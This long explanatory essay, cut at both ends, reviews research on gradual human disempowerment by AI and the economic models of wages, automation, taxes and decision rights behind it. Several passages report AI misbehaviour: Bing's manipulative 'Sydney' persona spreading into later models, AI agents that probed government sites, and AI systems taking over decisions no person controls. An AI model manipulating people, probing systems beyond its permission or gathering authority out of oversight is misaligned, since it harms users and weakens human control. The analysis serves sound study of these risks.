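If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulates, an idea could survive even if it did nothing to sustain a human community. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later AI models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model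 from a different company. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows that machines can help preserve an idea, but not yet that an idea can survive without people.

AI could also speed up cultural change. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games. An AI system that tests thousands of messages a day on people might find a new weakness in them long before they learned to guard against the last one. People would still have good reasons to use such systems, since an AI companion or tutor can be more patient than most people.

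The cultural part of the argument is weaker than the parts about work and government. Very harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries in communities that survived them, so it is unclear how much protection people would lose if ideas no longer depended on humans to survive and spread.

### How one loss weakens other defences

Residents of a town who lose their bargaining power at work might hope to recover it through politics. If a company replaced most of its drivers with AI, the council could tax the company and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden of protecting residents' interests to the state. Residents who used to fund the council would now live on its payments. If the council closed the youth club, they could not threaten to withhold taxes, and some might keep quiet for fear of losing their payments.

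Other remedies carry similar risks. A government that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they may hear. Giving voters a more direct say protects them from officials but leaves policy more exposed to whoever shapes their opinions. Companies can spend money to influence both law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

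These links can also help people. An angry public can make a government restrict a company, and a government can break up a company that has grown too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links as neutral towards human values. Losses of influence will therefore reinforce one another only if most firms, governments and individuals keep gaining by handing more over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this is likely because anyone who holds back falls behind, so their argument depends more on competition than on the links.

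### Losing influence while growing richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people lose their share of influence amid prosperity, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Suppose households spend 70 of the 100 units an economy produces each year. Later, the economy produces 2,000 units a year and households spend 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 7%, and most of what the economy produces goes to somebody or something else.

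Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible loss of human influence over culture to the experience of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there can use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely than ever, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A household that earned £30,000 and paid £12,000 for rent, food and heating might later earn £60,000 but find that the same things cost £65,000. Entertainment could still be almost free, since it needs little land. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine supply chains for human goods shrinking until some necessities are hard to find. They compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

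Whether people grow poor in this way depends on what they own. Landowners can sell their land or rent it out at the higher price, but tenants have no land to sell. Landowners also need a state that will enforce their property rights against much richer bidders, so Drago and Laine distrust any arrangement in which people are comfortable but have no power.

### Power to a few people or to AI systems

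Most people could lose influence to a few others, or everyone could lose it. Drago and Laine focus on the first outcome. They argue that states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can remove leaders through votes or credible threats. If AI brings in the taxes and profits instead, the first reason disappears, and they expect AI policing to weaken the second, at least in autocracies. They call this the "intelligence curse".

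According to this argument, strong demand for human work would not prevent most people from losing influence. Parents, for example, may always want a human teacher for their children, but states pay for schools partly because educated people later pay more tax, and parents without wages cannot pay the teacher themselves. The job could disappear even if nobody wanted a machine to do it.

Drago and Laine expect large office firms to cut staff from the bottom up. A firm first hires fewer juniors, then lays off those it has, then removes layers of managers, until a few executives direct many AI agents. People without money would also find it harder to rise, because an investor who now needs a talented founder could instead fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI. In their mildest scenario, everyone lives well in something like a much richer but more unequal Norway, and people's standing depends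 on what their families owned before AI took over the work.

Power passes to AI systems when even the owners cannot use it. Suppose three shareholders own the company that plans the town. If they want the footbridge kept and the AI system keeps it, three people hold the power that 50,000 residents have lost. But the plan may be so complicated that the shareholders approve whatever the system recommends, especially if the last company to overrule its system lost its contracts to a rival. Then no person is choosing what happens to the bridge, even if the AI system has never disobeyed anyone.

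The first outcome could lead to the second. Drago and Laine think some boards may eventually replace the last executives with AI, though they call this their most speculative step. They still expect that people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will keep a permanent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

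The two outcomes also need different remedies. Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have AI systems that serve them individually and a share of control over the AI economy. That would help protect people against a few rich owners. But 50,000 residents with equal shares in the planning company could feel the same pressure as three shareholders to approve a plan that none of them understood. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI produces. Whoever had enough authority to enforce those rules could become the small group that Drago and Laine fear.

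### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that this scenario is unlikely to unfold as described because it includes so little resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues portray technology as driving society while people look on. Every feedback loop they describe makes the loss of influence worse.

He describes several social processes that could do so. People act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does, just as savers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They also organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI through bargaining and a strike. Individuals who feel that somebody is taking away a freedom often try to win it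 back, which psychologists call reactance.

Early choices can also constrain later ones for a long time, as when an 1846 Act of Parliament settled Britain's railway gauge. If the town's first contract had let the council change one part of the plan on its own, later contracts might have copied that clause. Countries will also differ. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour and welfare traditions to soften the shock of lost jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how AI spreads.

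He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect AI to transform everything. If they reacted strongly enough, they could redirect AI's development before it reached the point they feared, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised opposition except to explain why it might fail. But his examples show that opposition needs leverage as well as anger. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts. The loom-breakers, whose employers already had machines, had a direct impact that Jedlička accepts was short-lived. As with the shorter working week, people may have to act while employers and governments still need them.

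National differences also protect people less than they seem to if countries compete. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states limiting AI to preserve human influence will lose economic power to states that do not. Jedlička does not claim to predict what will happen. He allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might end up stronger.

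### Would slow adoption leave time?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to change society over decades. By "normal" they mean that people should not picture AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

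A review in Jotwell explains three stages in the rise of a technology. Building a better language model is *invention*. Turning it into a useful legal research tool is *innovation*. Getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is *diffusion*, which takes longest. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects on the economy, and that people have a lot of collective agency over what those effects will be.

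Some evidence from early 2026 fits this account. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* cites a large survey in which 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 38% of employees said at the end of 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same share as three months earlier. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports that even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks AI is improving very fast, said its economic effects lagged far behind its abilities. But productivity and employment are poor measures of influence, because a firm can let an AI system choose its suppliers without producing more or dismissing anyone.

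Slow diffusion also fits the gradual scenario. If the town's employers replaced 3% of the remaining human roles each year, no single year's loss would look alarming, but after thirty years only 40% of the roles would be left. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as accepting that AI could replace people in much of their work within a few decades, though its author worries that they misunderstood him. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

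In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he expects jobs to change radically rather than vanish. If he is right about jobs, people will keep much of their leverage however far AI spreads, but if he is right only about the pace of change, they will have more time to influence the outcome.

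Researchers also disagree about what policymakers should do. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Kapoor, advises them to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". A council that followed this advice would bring AI into every office and prepare for failures. If it followed Kulveit and colleagues instead, it would reserve some decisions for people and keep planners who could redraw the plan without AI. The council could do both, but it would have to pay the planners every year, and in most years they would seem unnecessary.

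### Would people notice and coordinate?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing their loss of influence would be enough for people to stop it. They suggest ways to notice it sooner, such as measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are to understand. But a rise in GDP can hide the loss, and a firm or country that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If people agreed on restrictions, the more costly ones would also create stronger incentives to evade them.

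Drago and Laine hope that AI could make agreement easier, for example by helping large groups negotiate, but they expect AI to replace a lot of human labour before such tools are ready.

Events in 2026 provide a partial test, because by September several leaders of AI companies were openly worried about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. OpenAI also delayed its own development. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training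 only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI development. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast companies develop AI or how much authority people give it. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

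The agreement is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of coordination, since fierce rivals reached it within weeks. But the companies jointly promised to accept more checking, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down together. Anthropic's policy shows how competition limits such promises. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

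The accord was only days old in early October, and governments sometimes turn voluntary promises into law. But even a strict version would address a different danger from most people losing influence. When AI agents probe government websites, people can investigate the incident and blame a company, but there may be no incident when a council closes a planning office it no longer seems to need. A president and six executives signed the accord, so it could also make AI safer without giving anyone else more say over how AI develops.

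## Economic models of human work beside capable AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence partly because the economy will no longer depend on their work. Several economists have modelled wages in that case. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with computing power. He finds that people could keep working for wages while almost all income went to the owners of computers. Restrepo discloses that he has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

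### When computing power can do all valuable work

Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replace any human work, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit. He includes physical work, because computers can control machines, and even therapy. He doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if a machine offered them the skill of a team of the world's best therapists at any hour.

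For each kind of work, let *L* be the hours people work, *Q* the computing power firms use for it, and *α* the computing power needed to replace one of those hours. The economy gets *L* + *Q*/*α* hours' worth of that work. If it takes 50 units of computing power to replace an hour of bookkeeping, 500 units do as much bookkeeping as a person does in ten hours.

Restrepo calls work *bottleneck work* if, for the economy to keep growing, either people or machines must do more of it or its price must rise without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. The rest is *supplementary work*, whose price does not rise without limit even if the amount done stays fixed while the economy grows. He suggests that this includes the arts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

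Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy and machines did everything else. As computing power grew, the economy would have more of everything except energy, so an extra unit of energy would become more and more valuable. Sooner or later it would be worth using computing power to produce energy, however much that took. People could still work in power stations, but the economy would no longer depend on them for energy.

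Some supplementary work may stay human because replacing people costs more than it saves. If a waiter earns £12 an hour and replacing him would take £30 of computing power an hour, the restaurant keeps him. But his wage can't rise above £30 for long, because the restaurant would then replace him. An economy could therefore have many jobs that only people do, none of which offers ever-rising wages.

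People who do the same work as machines earn what it would cost to replace them. If a unit of computing power costs 40p, a bookkeeper whose hour of work takes 50 units to replace earns £20 an hour. Her wage stays above zero because computing power is scarce and each hour she works frees 50 units for other uses.

### A steady wage and a shrinking share

In the simplest case, a unit of human work (*L*) and a unit of computing power (*Q*) produce the same amount, so output is *Y* = *L* + *Q*. Suppose total human work stays at 1 unit while computing power grows from 1 unit to 9 and then to 999.

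| Computing power | Total output | Wage for 1 unit of work | Labour's share of income | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The wage stays at 1 because an extra unit of human work always adds 1 unit of output. Workers can buy as much at the end as at the beginning, but the economy is 500 times as large, and all the growth has gone to the owners of computing power.

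The last column measures workers' leverage, which equals labour's share of income here but can differ from it. Suppose that before AGI people had to operate every machine, so that output was √(*L* × *Q*). With 1 unit of each, workers would also have received half of all income, but a walkout would have stopped all production. The change to *Y* = *L* + *Q* therefore halves their leverage, and an official who tracked only labour's share of income would miss this because the share stays at 50%.

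Restrepo ends his paper by saying that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In the last row of the table, output would fall by only 0.05% if half of all people stopped working.

The leverage figures rest on the assumption that owners can immediately move computing power to whatever work the strikers have left. In practice that might take weeks, and a strike by a few technicians at a large data centre could do much more damage than their share of income suggests.

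Restrepo's model and the other economists' models discussed below predict wages and shares of income, not political power. They don't include voters, courts or police. Whether a government needs people's work might not determine whether it listens to them.

Restrepo also considers how an economy might reach this point. If computing power is scarce, firms automate one task after another as they can afford the computing power, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If firms have plenty of computing power but lack the right algorithms, each breakthrough can change wages suddenly. Workers who can still do something that machines can't may earn a large premium, and they would have the most leverage shortly before the last of their tasks is automated and the premium disappears.

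### Would workers gain?

Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so employers in a competitive economy would have to pay them at least as much in total as they earned before. But individual workers can still lose, and the argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies want. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, which would help landowners more than tenants.

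Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, are less sure that workers would gain from full automation. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power at all. Today's workers already use computers and may earn more because of them, so they could lose from further automation even if workers in 1900 would have gained from the entire change. They also cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks, and warn that the shareholders of AGI companies might gain enough political power to stop workers being paid what their work adds.

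Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power can replace all human work. People watch athletes partly because they care about human struggle, and more computing power wouldn't make a robot's sprint a human achievement. Yet Thompson and colleagues think most of Restrepo's results could survive this objection, because output can grow without limit as long as machines do enough of the work. If sport is supplementary, athletes could keep their jobs while labour's share of income still fell almost to zero.

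Their other doubts are about speed. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Rare minerals could also limit growth, even if labour did not. Such limits would give people more time, but they would change the long-run outcome in Restrepo's model only if they were permanent.

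### When some essential tasks stay human

A small change to Restrepo's first assumption could reverse his result. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which machines can also replace people in a task, but some tasks may stay human permanently. Every task is a *weak link*, meaning that a shortage of any one task limits total output, however much the economy has of the others.

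Suppose each delivery needs one van trip and one person to carry the parcel upstairs, and the town's carriers can take up 100 parcels a day. If the vans can make only 50 trips a day, vans are scarce. If self-driving vans can make 1,000 trips, the town still gets only 100 deliveries, and an extra van trip is worth nothing. Van owners then compete for carriers until the carriers receive almost all the income, even though machines could be doing most of the work. Once a robot can climb the stairs cheaply, carriers are no longer scarce and Restrepo's model applies.

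Jones and Tonetti measure how well extra output from one task makes up for a shortage of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, even infinite output from some tasks cannot make up for the lack of others. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

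Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% if *σ* were 0.5, and by even less at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider making a third of GDP infinitely productive, as a rough stand-in for all the thinking work that people do. That would raise GDP by less than a fifth if *σ* were 0.3, by half if it were 0.5, and to more than three times its present level if it were 0.75. The calculation is very sensitive to *σ*, and it leaves out any inventions that the extra thinking might produce.

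Their full model includes such inventions, and how income is divided in the long run depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, the share of income going to capital, which includes machines and computers, rises to 100%. If people keep 3% of tasks for good, capital's share falls to zero and workers receive all the income. In an intermediate case, the fraction of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share stays at about 36%.

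The models therefore differ on whether machines can eventually do every essential task at a finite cost. Restrepo assumes they can. Jones and Tonetti leave the question open, but they suggest that people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Whether a task is essential matters as much as whether a machine can do it. If people would lose little by having fewer live concerts, the economy can keep growing even if machines cannot replace musicians.

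As long as one essential task still needs humans, the workers who do it could stop all production by striking together. In Jones and Tonetti's model any worker can do that task, so all workers share this leverage. In a real economy, the leverage might belong to a few thousand specialists. Their employers would have an unusually strong reason to automate the task, and their government would have an unusually strong reason to ban the strike. Weak links also give power to people other than workers. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can be very costly, for example if somebody misuses AI to hack the financial system.

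It may be impossible for a long time to tell from economic data which future is coming. In simulations based on the history of American private business, Jones and Tonetti find that the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its current rate. They also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless humans still do some essential tasks.

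Critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the economists' fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will come earlier than the economists assume.

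The simulations also rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". From its answers, they calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, that minimum gap falls to 0.1 points. Their figures are preliminary, so they are better evidence that weak links can slow growth than of how large the slowdown will be.

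### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

Some workers can gain from AI while others lose, but the models so far treat it as competing with human work in general. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies work that depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people cannot easily write down or pass on. In its model, people differ in how much they know and problems differ in difficulty. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but this takes up the helper's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep the experts for problems the others cannot solve.

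Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge, with plenty of computing power to run them. Assistive AI can only answer questions, while *autonomous* AI can also do the work itself.

Suppose a junior in an accounts office can settle 40 of every 100 invoices, a senior can settle 90, and an AI system can settle 60. If the system only answers questions, the junior can ask it about the invoices she can't settle alone, and so settle 60. She no longer needs the senior for those 60, so the senior's help is worth less. If the system can also work alone, the office can run many copies that each settle 60 without the junior, and her wage may fall. But the senior can now leave the easier invoices to the copies, which are cheap to run and don't tire, and work only on the hardest ones.

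Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only assists, while the most knowledgeable earn more with autonomous AI. If autonomous AI is good enough, though, the least knowledgeable are also better off with it than with no AI, because its advice is cheap. The person whose knowledge the autonomous AI exactly matches always loses, and this includes the best human expert once AI knows as much as they do.

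According to Ide and Talamàs, most experiments in which AI helps novices more than other workers have tested AI assistants. These experiments may therefore provide little evidence about what happens when AI can work without novices.

Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because some computing power sits idle when AI may only assist. But people have more leverage when AI may only assist, because an assistant produces nothing unless someone asks it a question, so a walkout would stop all output. In the model, assistants are also so plentiful that computing power costs nothing, and people receive all the income. A government that allowed AI only to assist would keep people necessary but give up some output, and it would have to worry about countries that let AI do more.

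### The Turing Trap

Firms have reasons to choose AI that replaces people even when AI that helps people would do more good. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, managers and policymakers have too strong an incentive to automate. The trap is a situation in which machines have replaced so much human work that people without power cannot improve their position. He names it after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a human.

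Researchers find existing human skills convenient targets because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers can automate one task and measure the saving without changing the rest of the business, whereas to create a new service they might have to reorganise the whole firm and find new customers. Labour is also the biggest cost in most company budgets.

Firms also ignore some of the costs. Suppose one AI tool would replace some of a company's clerks and add £60,000 a year to its profits, but cost the clerks and their community £30,000. Another would help the clerks offer a new service, adding £50,000 to profits and £25,000 to wages. The second tool is worth £75,000 to everyone combined, and the first only £30,000. The company buys the first because it adds £10,000 more to its profits.

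Brynjolfsson also thinks that using machines to imitate people wastes much of what machines could do. He imagines that the legendary inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and goods such as clay pots, but nothing like modern living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. In Ide and Talamàs's model, output is higher with AI that works alone, but AI does not invent new kinds of products.

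His example is less convincing if machines can do research. A machine that only copied Greek potters would have made more pots, but one that could also do science might have discovered antibiotics without helping any human scientist. When Restrepo adds scientific work to his model, machines take over that work too, and output grows faster than computing power.

Brynjolfsson argues that people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI complements their work. But the town's delivery drivers lost bargaining power even though AI complemented their work, so a policy that rewards complementary AI would not necessarily prevent the loss of power that he calls the Turing Trap.

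### Taxes, transfers and ownership

If work no longer gave people much income or leverage, they might get both in other ways, though income would be easier to replace than leverage. In the last row of the table, a 1% tax on what computing power earns would raise almost 10 units, about ten times as much as all wages combined. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

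Governments that rely on taxing wages would need to find a new source of revenue first. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is capital's share of income, not the replacement cost in Restrepo's model, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 1, the maximum is 33% of GDP when labour's share of income is 50%, 9% when it is 10%, and 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

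Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies often charge for. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so Greece could tax its residents' AI use even if the company and its data centres were abroad. Irwin and colleagues prefer this to a tax on computing operations. If engineers halved the number of operations needed to write a website, the operations tax would raise half as much from each website, while the token tax would raise the same.

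The tax would apply only to final consumers. A family would pay it on an AI tutor, but a company that replaced its accounts clerk with AI would pay no tax on the tokens used to do her work. This avoids taxing the same product at every stage of production, but the tax would then raise revenue without giving the company a reason to keep the clerk.

A token tax would also be hard to enforce. AI companies could underreport tokens, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that for now auditors would need access to a company's internal systems to check. Firms that run open-source models on their own computers might avoid the tax entirely. Countries without AI companies could face pressure from those that have them, as when the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues propose that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

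They want governments to pass the tax soon, before AI revenue gives governments less reason to care about citizens. But to protect innovation, they suggest it might start only once AI profits become very large. The law would then have to survive until AI companies had the most to gain from getting it repealed and the most money to spend on the effort.

Even a tax that worked would give people income but not leverage. Brynjolfsson points out that people who lived on payments funded by such a tax would be in a weak position to prevent cuts.

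People who owned the computing power would have more leverage. In the last row of the table, withdrawing that power would stop 99.9% of output. But to use this leverage, these owners would need the right to decide what the computers did as well as a right to dividends, and millions of small shareholders would have to act together.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep such power for long. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compares them to the landed aristocracy, a comparison that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Aristocrats controlled politics and most of the capital, yet they lost their dominance within a century or two, peacefully in many countries. He argues that this was partly because industry created new kinds of capital, such as factories, that could grow much faster than farmland.

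Suppose a landowner has £1 million that grows by 2% a year, and an industrialist has £10,000 that grows by 10%. The industrialist catches up after about 61 years, even though the landowner's wealth grows every year. People who owned all of today's companies could fall behind in the same way if most future wealth came from AI systems or businesses that do not exist yet.

People could buy shares in new AI businesses, as the landowner could have bought shares in the factories. But they would have to recognise the right businesses early, and the founders might not want to sell. A public fund that received a fixed share of every new company would avoid both problems. A broad tax on AI profits would also cover new kinds of capital without anyone having to predict them. Either would keep people's share of income from shrinking as new companies grew, but only while a government was willing and able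 to collect from the richest companies. Millidge's aristocrats lost their position even though they controlled their governments when industry began to overtake them.

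## Models of who knows and who decides

People have some influence because they know things that their employers and governments don't. A depot may let a driver plan her own route because only she knows which streets flood and which customers sleep late. If an AI system learned all this from her van's tracker, the depot could plan the route without her, even if it still needed her to drive. She would keep her job and perhaps her pay, so an economist who tracked only wages would miss that she had lost her say over the route.

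### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planning cannot work well because no planner can have the knowledge it requires. He accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy, he said, also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which colleague has an unused skill, or which warehouse has spare stock when a delivery fails. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

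Such knowledge is hard to send to a planner because it changes from day to day and because statistics leave it out. To count things, a statistician has to treat them as alike. A count of forty idle vans in a town this morning might include one with a broken tail lift and another on the wrong side of a closed bridge. Hayek concluded that planners would have to find some way of leaving decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

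The person on the spot also needs to know what other people need, and Hayek thought prices could provide this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't have to know that the mine has closed, or who needs the remaining tin more than they do.

This argument gives ordinary people a claim to make decisions. According to Hayek, practically everyone has some unique information, which is useful only if others leave the decision to that person or get their active cooperation. But the claim rests on efficiency, so if the depot could use the driver's information as well as she can, she would need another reason to have a say over her route.

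### A headquarters and two local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people can. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Either headquarters or the manager can own a café's premises and ovens. The owner has the *decision rights* over them, the authority to decide how to use them.

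Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything, such as how hard a manager must try to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She will try less hard if she expects headquarters to take most of the benefit, and headquarters will put less effort into the chain if it expects the managers to take most of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore compare ownership arrangements by how strongly each encourages this kind of effort. Stronger incentives mean a larger *surplus*, which is what the chain earns minus the cost of everyone's effort.

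The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, *λ*, is the return on an extra hour of effort when headquarters can direct both cafés together, divided by the return when it has only one. If an hour spent on a new menu brings in £20 at one café and £40 when both can use it, *λ* is 2. Local autonomy, *α*, is the fraction of the one-café return that the manager could earn without headquarters. If she could make £10 from that hour on her own, *α* is 0.5.

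The three parties divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them the average of what they add across all the orders in which they could join the business. Let *v* be the £20 return on an hour's effort when a manager and headquarters work with her café alone. Under either arrangement, she gets a third of what her effort adds when all three parties work together. If headquarters owns the cafés, she also gets *λv*/6. If she owns her café, she gets *v*/6 + *αv*/2 instead, because she could leave and take the café with her. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

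*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Owning the cafés never weakens headquarters' incentive, so central ownership is then better overall. When *α* is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A chain with a *λ* of 3 does better under central ownership, but a chain with a *λ* of 2 might too, for instance if headquarters' work on recipes and suppliers matters far more than anything the managers do.

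The result reverses if each café depends on knowledge that its manager cannot pass on. Headquarters could own both cafés but could not run either without its manager. Owning them would therefore not strengthen its own incentive, while each manager would lose the option of running her café alone and would have less reason to study her customers. Local ownership is then better, however large *λ* is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

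They expect AI to make much more knowledge transferable. Companies can digitise paper records, train AI on transcripts of experts at work, and find patterns no person could have found. A shopkeeper might once have been better placed than a distant executive to know that a customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from checkout data. Once headquarters can acquire what the managers know, the threshold of 1 + 3*α* applies again.

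### Running many sites from the centre

A headquarters might have all this knowledge and still be unable to use it in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* sites, of which headquarters can process only *K*. It gets the coordination gain only at those *K* sites. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

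In a chain of eleven cafés with *α* at 0.5, the second bracket is 1.6. If headquarters can process two cafés, *N*/*K* is 5.5 and the threshold is 8.8, so coordination would have to multiply the return on effort almost ninefold. If AI lets headquarters process all eleven, the threshold falls to 1.6. A chain with a *λ* of 3 would pass the threshold once headquarters could process six cafés.

This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. At *K* = 2, a *λ* of 3 is far below 8.8, but that does not prove that the managers should own their cafés. As *K* rises, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better for more chains, but it does not give the point where local ownership stops being better.

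The formula also treats coordination as all or nothing. A café gains the same multiple whether headquarters coordinates it with one other café or with ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A real chain might get most of the benefit from coordinating three cafés that share a bakery, and very little from adding the other eight.

### Who keeps the gain

A larger surplus need not benefit everyone who helps produce it. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) shows this with a model of a wholesaler and a retailer. Revenue is √(*L*<sub>W</sub> × *L*<sub>R</sub>), where *L*<sub>W</sub> is the wholesaler's effort and *L*<sub>R</sub> is the retailer's, and effort of *L* costs each of them *L*²/2. At first each has information that the other needs, so they split the revenue equally.

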